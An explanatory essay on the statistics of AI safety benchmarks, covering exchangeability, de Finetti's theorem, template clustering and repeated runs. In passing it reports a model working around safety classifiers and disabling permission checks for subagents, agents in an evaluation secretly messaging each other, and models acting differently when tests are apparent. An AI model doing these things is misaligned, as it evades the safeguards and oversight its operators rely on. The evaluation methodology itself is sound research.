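# When repeated benchmark outcomes can be treated as exchangeable draws from a latent failure rate

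## Benchmark outcomes and the failure rates they might estimate

An AI safety benchmark is a set of test cases that evaluators use to measure how often an AI model does something it shouldn't, such as helping with a crime. Each test ends in a pass or a failure, and the usual summary is a percentage with an error margin. The textbook formula for that margin treats the results as independent draws from one unknown failure rate, like tosses of a coin with an unknown bias. This assumption is reasonable for some benchmarks, but it is often doubtful because many test cases share a template or an author, or because some appeared in the model's training data. The margin can then be far too small. Statisticians call the condition that justifies the coin comparison exchangeability, which means roughly that the order of the results carries no information.

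### Items, runs and graders

An item is one test case, either a single prompt or, for an agent (a model that uses tools such as a web browser over many steps), a whole task. A run is one attempt by the model at one item. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so two runs of the same item can end differently.

After each run, a grader decides whether the model failed. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes three kinds of grader. Code can check for a forbidden string or run a test on the model's output. It is cheap and repeatable, but it can misjudge a good answer that takes an unexpected form. A second language model can judge free text, but its verdicts vary between calls, and evaluators have to check them against human judgments. Human experts set the standard, but they are slow and expensive. The outcome is the grader's verdict, coded 1 for a failure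 and 0 otherwise.

Organisations use different terms. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), uses "test item" for an item and "trial" for a run. Anthropic also uses "trial", but it uses "outcome" for the state an agent leaves behind, such as whether a flight reservation exists in the airline's database, whereas the statistical analysis requires only each run's score of 0 or 1.

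The recorded 0 or 1 can be wrong. Anthropic describes a flight-booking item that Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" by finding a loophole in the airline's policy, which got the user a better result than the item's designers had planned for. A failure rate is a rate of graded failures, so it includes the grader's mistakes, and running more items does not remove them.

### Three failure rates

If you run a model on item i many thousands of times, the share of failures settles down to a number pᵢ, the item's failure rate. These rates can differ a lot within one benchmark. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds 90% of the time on one task and 50% on another, so its failure rates are 10% and 50%.

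The benchmark failure rate is the average of the item failure rates over the n items actually on the list:

p̄ = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

It is 30% for a benchmark with only those two tasks. Evaluators with enough compute can measure it as precisely as they like by rerunning the same items.

The population failure rate, μ, is the average failure rate over a target population, meaning all the cases, seen and unseen, that the result is meant to cover. Even unlimited runs of the same two tasks can't estimate μ precisely, because other tasks might be much easier or harder. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) bases its statistics on this idea, assuming that a benchmark's questions are drawn at random from an infinite, unseen "super-population". *evalci* (2026), a paper on a Python library for comparing evaluations, also treats a benchmark score as a noisy estimate of a population quantity,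 and criticizes the field for mostly reporting scores as if they were exact.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) describes two deterministic models that answer the same 100 true-or-false questions. One gets 50 right and the other 52. A rerun would give the same scores, so the second model is certainly better on those 100 questions. But a model that can answer half the questions in the wider population will score 50 give or take about 5 (one standard deviation), depending on which 100 it gets. A two-question lead is therefore almost no evidence that the second model is better on the population.

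*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published in February by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), formalizes this distinction. It separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all potential items similar to those in the benchmark. Accuracy is one minus the failure rate, so these are 1 − p̄ and 1 − μ, respectively.

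The plain average of the scores estimates both benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy, but with different uncertainty. According to NIST's announcement of the report, the usual standard error (the standard deviation of the results divided by √n) gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy and needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy. Two models can also differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy. Keller and colleagues tested 22 models on three benchmarks and recommend mixed models, a kind of regression, to make the estimates more precise.

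The reason for the wider intervals is a piece of arithmetic that Miller sets out. The variance of a single outcome has two parts, one from which item the evaluator happened to draw and one from how the run happened to go:

variance of an outcome = variance of the item rates + average variance between runs of one item

In his worked case the item rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The variance between items is then 1/12 and the average variance between runs of the same item is 1/6, which add up to 1/4. With 400 items and one run of each, the standard error for the population is √(1/4 ÷ 400), or 2.5 percentage points. For the benchmark itself the items are fixed, so only the variance between runs counts and the standard error drops to about 2.0 points. In Wang's deterministic case the variance between runs is zero, so all the uncertainty is about the population.

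### Which safety claims need which rate

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells evaluators to decide the purpose of an evaluation before they run it. For a safety claim, much of that decision is choosing among the three rates.

Some claims are about a single item. If a particular request can get a dangerous recipe out of a model, the failure rate on that request matters even when the average failure rate on the other items is low. A user can also repeat the request. If each run has a 1% chance of failure and runs are independent given the item, the probability of at least one failure in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

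Other claims compare models on the same list. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single-turn harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. The benchmark failure rate is enough to support this claim if it covers only the requests in Anthropic's own test set. Wang compares such cases to a driving theory test with published questions, where those questions are all there is to know. He thinks these cases are the exception, and that most people use a benchmark score to learn about the ability behind it. That seems right for safety too, since few readers would take a report that a model got worse at refusing harmful requests to be only about the prompts tested.

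Most of the claims people care about are population claims, even when they aren't stated that way. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.1 had an overall harmless response rate of 98.76% (± 0.29%) on requests that violate the company's usage policy, which is a failure rate of 1.24%. Readers will naturally take this as a property of the model, and for that reading the margin of error has to account for the choice of prompts as well as random variation between runs. If many of the prompts resemble one another, it has to account for that too.

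Even a perfect estimate of μ may describe the wrong population. NIST's generalized accuracy concerns items similar to those in the benchmark, but real users may send different ones. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science treats this as a problem of external validity, and notes that a model may behave differently when something in the prompt suggests a test. Standard errors computed from benchmark outcomes don't account for differences between the benchmark and real use. Evaluators can partly avoid this problem by counting failures in actual use. For example, Anthropic's monitoring of its internal deployment caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, or starting subagents with those checks disabled, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. However, that rate counts only what the monitoring caught, and internal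 work at an AI company is a different population from use elsewhere.

### Independence, conditional independence and exchangeability

Two events are independent when learning about one leaves the probability of the other unchanged. In symbols, P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B).

Half the coins in a bag land heads 90% of the time, and the other half 10% of the time. Somebody draws one coin and tosses it repeatedly. An onlooker who doesn't know which kind it is gives the first toss a 50% chance of heads. If it lands heads, the probability that the coin is the 90% kind rises to 90%, so the onlooker's probability of heads on the second toss rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, which is 82%. The tosses are therefore dependent for this onlooker. They are independent for a friend who knows that the coin is the 90% kind, because the friend gives every toss a 90% chance of heads regardless of earlier results.

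There is no physical difference between the two, and no toss affects another. The dependence comes entirely from the onlooker's ignorance of the bias, which each toss reduces a little. Statisticians call the tosses conditionally independent given the bias. If θ is the bias and A and B are outcomes of two different tosses, then P(A and B | θ) = P(A | θ) × P(B | θ), where the bar means "given".

Outcomes are exchangeable when reordering them doesn't change their joint probability. Suppose a coin's chance of landing heads is either 0.9 or 0.1, with equal probability, and we don't know which. Heads then tails has probability ½ × 0.9 × 0.1 + ½ × 0.1 × 0.9, or 9%, and so does tails then heads. For longer sequences of a given length, the probability likewise depends only on the number of heads. Outcomes that are conditionally independent given one shared rate are always exchangeable, and Bruno de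 Finetti's theorem provides a converse, from exchangeability to an unknown rate.

However, the tosses are no longer exchangeable if someone draws two coins from the bag and tosses the first twice, then the second twice. Two tosses of the same coin have a 41% chance of both being heads and the same chance of both being tails, so heads, heads, tails, tails has a probability of about 17% (0.41 × 0.41). Heads, tails, heads, tails also contains two heads, but its probability is only 0.8% (0.09 × 0.09), about a twentieth as high. The order matters because the tosses come from two coins, even if the onlooker doesn't know about the switch.

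On a benchmark, the latent failure rate takes the place of the coin's bias. Which of the three rates it is depends on how the evaluators got their outcomes. If they run one item repeatedly, it is that item's failure rate. If they draw items independently from the target population and run each once, it is the population failure rate. The items still differ in difficulty, but before anyone knows which item comes next, the chance of a failure is the average, μ. The benchmark failure rate fits the coin comparison less well, because once the list is fixed and each item has its own pᵢ, running every item once is more like tossing n different coins than tossing one coin n times.

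### A refusal benchmark with 400 items

Suppose evaluators want to know how often a model helps with requests it should refuse. They write 40 templates, each a request with a blank, such as "Write a text message that tricks a pensioner into giving away their ___". They fill each blank in ten ways (bank PIN, email password, alarm code and so on) to make 400 items. They run the model once on each item, and the grader returns 1 if the model complies.

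The model fails eight items, five from one template and three from another. The other 38 templates have no failures.

The naive analysis ignores the templates. The estimated failure rate is 8/400, or 2%. For outcomes of 0 and 1, Miller gives the standard error as the square root of the rate times one minus the rate, divided by the number of items:

√(0.02 × 0.98 / 400) = 0.007

So the naive estimate is 2%, with a standard error of 0.7 percentage points. The standard error is meant to be the typical distance between the estimate and the true rate if the evaluators repeated the test with fresh sets of 400 items.

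The formula assumes that outcomes are independent given the failure rate. A single outcome with failure probability p has variance p(1 − p). The variance of the total over 400 outcomes is the sum of their variances plus a covariance term for every pair. Independence makes all the covariances zero, so dividing the total's variance by 400² gives p(1 − p)/400 as the variance of the observed failure rate. If items from the same template tend to fail together, their covariances are positive and the true standard error is larger than 0.7 points.

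Miller says his simple formula is for independently drawn questions, and he warns that several reading-comprehension questions about one passage break this assumption. Ten fillings of one sentence seem at least as closely related as those questions.

The naive calculation uses only the total counts, 8 failures in 400 outcomes, so it gives a standard error of 0.7 points whether the failures fall in eight different templates or in two. The question is when that error is right, and for which failure rate.

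## How exchangeability leads to an unknown rate

The standard error of 0.7 points is right if the 400 outcomes are independent given one failure rate. Nobody can observe such a rate, so assuming one needs a justification. In the 1930s Bruno de Finetti proved that a judgement about order is enough to justify the assumption. Suppose you think the order of the outcomes carries no information, and you would still think so however many more outcomes were added. Then your probabilities are the same as those of someone who believes that there is an unknown rate and that every outcome is an independent draw from it.

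### De Finetti's theorem

Write X₁, X₂, X₃ and so on for the outcomes, each of them 0 or 1. An endless sequence of outcomes is infinitely exchangeable if the first n of them are exchangeable for every n. Gavalakis, Johnson and Kontoyiannis (2024), in *Finite de Finetti bounds in relative entropy*, state the theorem as an equivalence. A sequence of 0s and 1s is infinitely exchangeable if and only if there is a probability distribution Q on the numbers from 0 to 1 such that, for every n,

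P(X₁ = x₁, …, Xₙ = xₙ) = ∫₀¹ θˢ (1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ˢ dQ(θ)

Here x₁, …, xₙ is a particular list of 0s and 1s, s is the number of 1s, or failures, and θ is a possible failure rate. The product θˢ (1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ˢ is the probability of that list if the rate is θ and the outcomes are independent. Q describes how probable the different values of θ are, and the integral averages the product over those values, weighted by Q. Statisticians call such an average a mixture. The bag of coins is a simple case, where Q puts weight ½ on each of 0.9 and 0.1.

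One direction is easy because the right-hand side depends only on s and n, so reordering the list can't change it. The other direction is surprising because it starts from an assumption about order and derives a rate that was not assumed.

Imperial College London's *The De Finetti 0-1 Representation Theorem*, a set of lecture notes, contains a short proof that works by imagining a much longer list. Take N outcomes and suppose someone tells you that K of them are failures, but not which ones. By exchangeability, every arrangement of the K failures is equally probable. So the first n outcomes are like n balls that you draw, without putting any back, from an urn with K balls marked 1 and N − K balls marked 0. The probability that the first two are both failures is

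K/N × (K − 1)/(N − 1)

The chance that two draws are both failures is 2.2% with N = 10 and K = 2. It is 3.98% with N = 1,000 and K = 200, close to the 4% for two independent draws at a rate of 20%. Removing a few balls from a large urn hardly changes the proportion of failures left, so as N grows, the draws get closer to independent draws at the rate K/N. You don't know K, so you average over your probabilities for K/N. The proof then uses Helly's theorem, a standard result about limits of distributions, to obtain Q from those probabilities as N goes to infinity.

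The proof also shows that θ is the share of failures in the infinite sequence, which the observed share approaches with probability one. So θ need not be a hidden property of the model. Whether it is one item's failure rate or the population's depends on whether you imagine the sequence continuing with more runs of that item or with new items from the population.

### Why the outcomes can't be negatively correlated

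The covariance of two outcomes is the probability that both are failures minus the product of their separate failure probabilities. In a mixture, two outcomes both fail with probability θ² once θ is given, so the probability of two failures is the average of θ², written E[θ²]. Each outcome on its own fails with probability E[θ]. Therefore

Cov(Xᵢ, Xⱼ) = E[θ²] − (E[θ])² = Var(θ)

Kerns and Székely (2006), in *Definetti's Theorem for Abstract Finite Exchangeable Sequences*, derive in a few lines that the covariance between two outcomes equals the variance of the latent rate, so it can't be negative. Suppose a coin drawn from the bag is equally likely to have a heads rate of 0.9 or 0.1. For two tosses of that coin, the probability of two heads is 0.41 and the product of the separate probabilities is 0.25, so the covariance is 0.16. The two possible rates each lie 0.4 from their average of 0.5,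 so their variance is also 0.16.

This is consistent with the naive formula, which sets every covariance to zero, because that formula describes the outcomes given θ. The standard error measures how far the observed failure rate tends to fall from θ. If θ is high, each outcome is more likely to be a failure and the observed rate tends to be high too, as it should be. The covariance that every pair shares through θ therefore doesn't make the observed rate a worse estimate of θ.

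The problem comes from pairs of outcomes that have higher covariance than the rest. Exchangeability rules these out, because swapping outcomes would otherwise change the probabilities. You can therefore reject infinite exchangeability by finding either that some pairs covary more than others or that pairs are negatively correlated. Lin, Frei and de la Peña (2026), in *Bounded Difference Concentration for Infinitely Exchangeable Sequences with Applications to AI*, treat the sign of the correlation as such a check for benchmark data.

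### Exchangeable lists that have no rate behind them

The theorem fails for some short lists. Suppose you know that exactly one of two outcomes is a failure, but have no idea which. Failure then pass has probability ½, and so does pass then failure, so the pair is exchangeable. If it were a mixture, the probability of two failures would be the average of θ². That probability is zero, so θ would have to be 0 for certain. The probability of two passes would be the average of (1 − θ)², which is also zero, so θ would have to be 1 for certain. No distribution of θ can meet both conditions, so the pair is not a mixture.

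This list can't be extended to a third outcome and stay exchangeable. Each outcome has only two possible values, so at least two of the three must match. But in an exchangeable list, every pair has the same probability of matching as the first pair, which is zero.

Weaker negative correlation also limits how long an exchangeable list can be, but the limit is higher. If N exchangeable outcomes each have variance σ² and any two have correlation r, the variance of their total is Nσ²[1 + (N − 1)r]. Since this can't be negative, r can't be lower than −1/(N − 1). Kerns and Székely point out that a correlation of −0.01 limits an exchangeable list to about 100 outcomes.

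Suppose a developer builds a benchmark from 200 items that an older model failed and 200 that it passed, then shuffles the old results. The shuffled results are exchangeable, but exactly 200 of them are failures, so each failure you read makes the next result slightly less likely to be a failure. You can't learn the older model's failure rate from this list, because the developer chose the share of failures.

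Kerns and Székely also proved that de Finetti's formula holds for every finite exchangeable list if Q may include negative weights. For the two outcomes with one failure, Q puts a weight of 2 on the rate ½ and a weight of −½ on each of the rates 0 and 1. The weights add up to 1, and the formula gives the correct probabilities. But a probability can't be negative, so a Q with negative weights can't express uncertainty about a real failure rate, which is how evaluators want to interpret it.

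Real benchmarks and real populations are finite, so it matters how badly the theorem fails when the sequence is long but not endless. Persi Diaconis and David Freedman answered this in *Finite Exchangeable Sequences* (1980). Take the first k outcomes of an exchangeable list of n, where each outcome has c possible values. The distance between their distribution and the closest mixture is at most

2ck / n

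For passes and failures c is 2, so the bound is 4k/n. The distance here is twice the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event, such as "more than ten failures". For k = 400 outcomes, an event's probability therefore differs from its probability under the mixture by at most 800/n. If the 400 outcomes belong to an exchangeable list of 80,000, the gap is at most one percentage point. With a list of 4,000, it could be as much as 20 points. If the 400 outcomes are the entire list, the formula gives 200 points, which is no constraint.

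Diaconis and Freedman showed with examples that the rate k/n can't be improved. For outcomes with infinitely many values, such as a grader's score on a continuous scale, their bound is k(k − 1)/n. For this bound to guarantee a gap of at most one point, 400 outcomes would have to come from a list of about eight million.

Their proof uses the same urn as before. Given the total number of failures in the list of n, the k outcomes are draws without replacement. The comparison mixture uses draws with replacement, which are independent given that total. Gavalakis and colleagues describe the share of each value in the full list as the natural choice for the unknown quantity in the mixture. For a finite population, the latent failure rate is therefore the failure rate in that population, including the cases nobody has run.

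### Updating on the 400 items

De Finetti proved that Q exists, but evaluators still have to choose it. In Bayesian statistics, Q is the prior, which describes what someone believes about θ before seeing the results. A common default is the uniform prior, which treats all rates from 0 to 1 as equally likely.

On the refusal benchmark, the model failed 8 items and passed 392. Multiplying the uniform prior by θ⁸(1 − θ)³⁹² and rescaling so that the total probability is 1 gives a beta distribution, Beta(9, 393). The density of Beta(a, b) is proportional to θᵃ⁻¹(1 − θ)ᵇ⁻¹, and its mean is a/(a + b). The uniform prior is Beta(1, 1), so the update adds the number of failures to a and the number of passes to b.

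Beta(9, 393) has a mean of 9/402, or about 2.2%, and a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points. It puts 95% of its probability between about 1.0% and 3.9%. The naive analysis gave 2% with a standard error of 0.7 points, so the two methods nearly agree. Their agreement isn't an independent check, because both assume that the outcomes are draws from one rate.

The same calculation predicts the next outcome. Lindley (1982), in *The Role of Randomization in Inference*, writes p(r, n) for the probability of a particular list of n outcomes with r failures. The probability that the next one fails is the probability of the longer list divided by the probability of the list so far:

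P(next outcome is a failure) = p(r + 1, n + 1) / p(r, n)

With a uniform prior this works out at (r + 1)/(n + 2), which is again 9/402.

The predicted chance of another failure depends on the prior. The Bayesian statistician Lindley compares twenty births in a maternity unit, all boys, with twenty tosses of a thumb tack that all land point up. He puts the probability of another boy at only a little over 0.51, because people know that the long-run share of boys is stable at around 51%. He knows nothing comparable about thumb tacks, so for him the probability of another point up is nearly 1. Similarly, an evaluator might know that similar models have failed about 1% of similar requests, and use a Beta(10, 990) prior. Eight failures in 400 would update that prior to Beta(18, 1382), and the predicted chance of another failure would be 1.3% instead of 2.2%.

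Like the naive standard error, both predictions use only the count and ignore the templates. If the next item is an eleventh filling of the template that failed five times out of ten, hardly anyone would put its chance of failure at 2.2%. For an item from a forty-first template, 2.2% might be a sensible guess, but the range from 1.0% to 3.9% is probably too narrow, because a template's ten fillings can all fail or pass for the same reason.

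The 400 items form 1,800 pairs from the same template, and both items failed in 13 of them (0.72%). Of the 78,000 pairs from different templates, both items failed in 15 (about 0.02%). If the items were exchangeable, every pair would have the same probability of both items failing. The observed shares could differ by luck, and only two templates produced any failures, but a ratio of nearly 40 gives an evaluator good reason to doubt that the items are exchangeable.

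### Why shuffling the items doesn't help

An evaluator might try to solve this by randomly shuffling the 400 outcomes and discarding the template labels. Every ordering is then equally probable, so the shuffled list is exchangeable, whatever the items were like. Since exchangeable outcomes behave like draws from an unknown rate, the naive standard error seems to be right after all.

The shuffled list is exchangeable, but shuffling doesn't make the estimate more reliable. The estimate uses only the total of 8 failures in 400, which a shuffle doesn't change. If the templates made that total less reliable before the shuffle, it is just as unreliable afterwards.

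The theorem shouldn't be applied to a list that stops at 400 outcomes, and Diaconis and Freedman's bound guarantees nothing for that list alone. The shuffled outcomes are draws without replacement from an urn with exactly 8 failures and 392 passes, so the failure rate is 2%, which the evaluator already knows. To learn about any other rate, the evaluator has to extend the sequence to cases that aren't on the list. Shuffling doesn't make those cases exchangeable with the listed ones, because it only reorders the list.

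If someone draws two coins from the bag, tosses each twice and shuffles the four results, any two of those results come from the same coin with probability ⅓. Results from the same coin match 82% of the time and results from different coins match 50% of the time, so any two of the four match with probability 61%. If the person then draws a third coin and tosses it once, the new result matches any given one of the four with probability 50%. The five results are therefore not exchangeable, because exchangeability would require every pair to match with the same probability.

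On the refusal benchmark, two items picked at random from the shuffled list have a 9/399, or 2.3%, chance of sharing a template. A listed item never shares a template with an item from a new one. If fillings of one template tend to fail together, the outcomes of listed items are therefore slightly more correlated with each other than with the outcomes of items from new templates. The difference is small for a single pair, but the list contains 79,800 pairs, and their covariances together increase the variance of the total number of failures by a factor called the design effect.

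Randomization does help if it comes earlier, when the items are chosen. Imagine a pool of 80,000 items, made from 8,000 templates with ten fillings each, and two teams that can each run 400 items. One team picks 400 individual items at random. Their outcomes are exchangeable with those of the 79,600 items it didn't run, so the finite version of the theorem applies, and the naive standard error is about right for the pool's failure rate. The sample will contain only about nine pairs of items that share a template. The other team picks 40 templates at random and runs all ten fillings of each, which gives it 1,800 such pairs. Both teams can shuffle their results into lists that look alike, but shuffling doesn't make the second team's items exchangeable with the ones it left out.

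Even the first team's result applies only within the pool. Lindley raises this difficulty for medical trials by asking whether you, as a new patient, are exchangeable with the patients in the trial. In his example, 40 of 80 patients receive a treatment. Half of the treated patients die, compared with 60% of the untreated, so the treatment looks helpful. But 30 of the treated patients had a protective characteristic, and only 10 of the untreated did. Treated patients died more often than untreated ones both among those with the characteristic (40% versus 30%) and among those without it (80% versus 70%).

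The treatment raised the death rate by ten points in both groups. For a new patient who is equally likely to have the characteristic or not, and whose treatment doesn't depend on it, Lindley's formula gives a 60% risk of death with treatment and 50% without it, the reverse of the trial's overall figures. Someone who didn't know about the characteristic might well have thought the treated patients were exchangeable with one another. But they were not exchangeable with the new patient, because they had been selected for treatment in a way that he would not be.

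Benchmark authors also select which requests to include. If they write mostly blunt requests, while people who misuse the model mostly disguise theirs, the benchmark results may predict the outcome of the next blunt request well but that of the next real request poorly. Shuffling the benchmark requests doesn't fix this, because they are still mostly blunt.

### Whether benchmark items are a sample of anything

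A critic could object that nobody drew the 40 templates from a population, so it's unclear what the standard error is supposed to measure. A few people wrote the templates, perhaps over a few weeks, and stopped when they had 40.

Miller assumes a super-population of questions, which he calls hypothetical, so that an evaluator can study the skill behind the answers and not just the answers to one list of questions. When questions come in groups, he assumes that the groups, rather than the individual questions, are independent draws. This approach needs no prior, and it connects benchmarks to the ordinary statistics of surveys and experiments.

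Someone who takes this view has to say what the population is and why the items resemble a random sample from it. The most natural population is everything that the people who wrote the templates might have written. The 40 templates are plausibly typical of that population, but few people care about its failure rate. The requests that real users will send are a more interesting population, but it is much harder to argue that 40 templates written by a few people resemble a random sample of those. The argument is easy only when evaluators do sample, for example by picking prompts at random from a log of real conversations. Even then, it applies only to the conversations in that log and not to next year's.

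De Finetti's approach doesn't require a population. Lindley and Novick (1981), in *The Role of Exchangeability in Inference*, describe inference as reasoning from a population or a sample to a new individual. They say the connection can rest on either de Finetti's exchangeability or the statistician Ronald Fisher's idea of a subpopulation to which the individual belongs. Exchangeability holds, however the items came to exist, if you could swap any item on the list for the new case without changing your probabilities, given everything you know.

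An old objection to assuming exchangeability is that the things being modeled usually differ, and people know they do. *Understanding exchangeability in statistical modeling* (2022), a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, describes Oscar Kempthorne's 1972 objection to a model that treated schools as exchangeable. He asked whether that was "practically realistic", given records showing that schools differ widely.

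Differences alone don't refute exchangeability. The coins in the bag differ a great deal, but an onlooker who can't tell them apart may still treat the next coin like the last one. The judgement fails when you know something that links particular items to particular results, or some items to each other. Kempthorne's point applies when you have such knowledge, since he was talking about recorded differences. Lindley's remedy is to group the units by the relevant differences you can recognize, such as sex in a medical trial, and to judge exchangeability within each group. Template labels are also recorded, so an evaluator who knows them can't justify exchangeability by claiming that the items are indistinguishable.

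The harder problem for this view is that exchangeability is a personal judgement. Lindley accepts that two people may analyse the same results differently and writes that only further experiments can bring them to agree. This is awkward for a safety claim, because a company that built a model may honestly judge the 400 items exchangeable with what users will send, a regulator may honestly disagree, and the theorem gives neither a reason to change its judgement. Draper, Hodges and colleagues (1993), in *Exchangeability and Data Analysis*, ask how far such judgements of similarity can rest on data and how far they must rest on "pure faith". Some of the judgement can rest on data, since the pair counts above are evidence about whether fillings of one template tend to pass or fail together, but no outcome on the list can show that a future request will be like the listed ones.

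The population and judgement views are closely related. Independent draws from a population with an unknown failure rate are exchangeable, and by de Finetti's theorem, anyone who judges an infinite sequence exchangeable can calculate as if such a population existed. Related templates undermine both views for the same reason. The judgement view fits most benchmarks better because it describes what evaluators do when they generalize from items that nobody sampled. It also replaces a vague question about an imaginary population with one that people can debate by examining the items. When the items were randomly sampled, the population view is stronger, because an outsider can check how the evaluators drew the sample without having to share anyone's opinion.

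For the refusal benchmark, neither view justifies treating the 400 items as 400 draws, but both are easier to defend when applied to templates. If the evaluators know of nothing that distinguishes one template from another, they can judge the 40 templates exchangeable with a forty-first, or suppose that all 41 came from one population of templates. Their evidence about the population failure rate is then 40 template results, 38 of them without any failures.

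## Repeated runs of the same item

Forty templates don't provide much evidence, but writing more takes time. Rerunning the existing items is far easier. If the evaluators run each of the 400 items 20 times and the failure rate stays at 2%, the naive formula gives a standard error of 0.16 percentage points for the 8,000 outcomes, down from 0.7. Whether this smaller standard error is accurate depends on which failure rate they want to estimate and whether an item's runs are independent given its failure rate.

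### When runs of one item are independent

It is reasonable to treat runs of item i as independent given its failure rate pᵢ under five conditions:

- The model's weights and settings are the same in every run.
- Every run starts from a fresh context, with no text from earlier runs.
- Every run uses its own random numbers.
- The runs share no memory, cache or environment.
- The grader applies the same standard to every run.

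Companies sometimes update a model without changing its name. If an update halfway through an evaluation raises an item's failure rate from 2% to 10%, the 20 runs don't share a single failure rate, and runs from the same side of the update resemble each other more, on average, than runs from opposite sides. Changing the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a user's message) or shortening the time limit partway through can have the same effect.

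If evaluators send a request 20 times in one conversation, the later answers can depend on the earlier ones. One refusal may make the next more likely, so that the first outcome determines the other 19.

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a probability, and the software picks one using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. Runs that reuse the seed can produce the same text, and so can runs under deterministic decoding, where the software always picks the most probable token. Either way, 20 identical runs count as one observation. Pooling them as independent runs shrinks the standard error by a factor of √20, or about 4.5, even though the repeats add no information.

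A cache that stores the first answer and returns it for every identical prompt causes the same problem. Agents can also change the task for the next run, for example by deleting a file or leaving a folder of notes. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on professional tasks in business software, resets the software to the same starting state before each run. However, separate environments don't always keep agents apart. In August 2026, METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that supposedly isolated agents in an evaluation had exchanged messages on a shared board that nobody had authorized.

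Runs can stay independent even if the grader makes mistakes. If a language model judges each answer separately and its mistakes are random, they become part of the item's rate of graded failures. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a study of agents that use images and tools, measured this noise by having the judge grade the same recorded runs three times. The agents' success rates varied with a standard deviation of 0.95 points for GPT-5.4 and 0.79 points for Kimi 2.6. When the two models did all the tasks afresh, the standard deviations were 1.21 and 0.70 points. Three repetitions are too few to compare these numbers closely, but the judge's noise was clearly not negligible. Grading mistakes make runs dependent when several runs share one, for instance because someone rewrites the judge's instructions after run 10.

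### Why unequal items matter only when you rerun them

Even if all five conditions hold, the items still differ in difficulty. This doesn't make the outcomes dependent when evaluators draw items at random and run each one once, because every outcome then has the same chance μ of being a failure, whatever the earlier results were. Similarly, coin tosses are independent if each toss uses a new coin drawn from a very large bag.

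If each item is run 20 times, the pooled runs are not exchangeable unless all the items have the same failure rate. Let σ² be the variance of the item rates in the population. Runs of two different items both fail with probability μ², so their covariance is zero. Two runs of the same item both fail with probability E[pᵢ²] = μ² + σ², so their covariance is σ². Every pair in an exchangeable list has the same covariance, which here requires σ² = 0.

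σ² depends on the model as well as the items. With one run per task, an agent that always fails the same 10% of tasks gets about the same score as one that fails every task 10% of the time. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which draws on more than 500 benchmark runs of 14 models with five runs per task, argues that evaluators should report this difference. Developers can look for the cause of failures that always occur on the same tasks, but have no such starting point when the failures vary from run to run. Rerunning a task adds no information for the agent with fixed failures, but is as informative as running a new task for the agent that fails at random.

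### Splitting the variance

Most models fall between those two agents. To see how much reruns help with these models, suppose evaluators draw n items independently and run each one k times. Let p̂ᵢ be the share of item i's runs that fail. Given pᵢ, this share is an average of k independent outcomes, each with variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), so it has mean pᵢ and variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/k.

The law of total variance adds the variance of the expected value to the average of the variance:

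Var(p̂ᵢ) = σ² + E[pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)] / k

The average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is E[pᵢ] − E[pᵢ²], or μ − μ² − σ². The estimate μ̂ is the mean of n independent values of p̂ᵢ, which divides the variance by n:

Var(μ̂) = σ²/n + (μ − μ² − σ²)/(nk)

Zhang, Cai and Chen (2025) prove this formula for benchmarks in *Beyond the Singular*. The between-item term, σ²/n, doesn't depend on k, while the within-item term shrinks with every extra run. When each item runs once (k = 1), the σ² terms cancel and leave the naive formula, μ(1 − μ)/n, which is therefore correct even if the items have different failure rates.

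The benefit of reruns fades quickly. In Miller's case of evenly spread item rates, where the two parts of the variance are 1/12 and 1/6, k runs multiply the variance from a single run by (1 + 2/k)/3. With 400 items, the standard errors are:

| Runs per item | Total runs | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 2.50 |
| 2 | 800 | 2.04 |
| 4 | 1,600 | 1.77 |
| 6 | 2,400 | 1.67 |
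| 20 | 8,000 | 1.51 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 1.44 |

Four runs per item halve the variance, and no number of runs can remove more than two thirds of it. Running 800 different items once each would give the same standard error, 1.77 points, as running 400 items four times each, with half as many runs. Miller advises increasing the number of runs per item, k, only until the within-item variance divided by k is much smaller than the between-item variance. Rerunning can still be sensible when new items are expensive to write, but additional runs soon add little precision.

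### Fifty items run 20 times each

Suppose a benchmark has 50 items and the evaluators run each one 20 times. Two items fail 15 times each, and the other 48 never fail. That makes 30 failures in 1,000 runs, or 3%. Pooling all the runs gives a standard error of

√(0.03 × 0.97 / 1,000) = 0.54%

Miller rejects this calculation because several answers to one question are not independent draws. He computes the standard error from the item means instead. Here two of the means are 0.75 and 48 are 0, so their variance is

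[2 × (0.75 − 0.03)² + 48 × (0 − 0.03)²] / 49 = 0.022

and the standard error is √(0.022/50), or 2.1%. This is almost four times the pooled figure. For estimating the population failure rate, the 1,000 runs are worth about as much as 66 different items run once each. (Treating related items as one group, in the same way, leads to clustered standard errors.)

The larger error makes sense because the estimate depends entirely on two items. If 4% of the items in the population are like those two, a fresh set of 50 has a 13% chance of containing no such items, which would give an estimate of 0%, and a 14% chance of containing four or more, which would give an estimate of 6% or more. Unlimited reruns of the original 50 items would only reduce the standard error from 2.10% to 2.08%.

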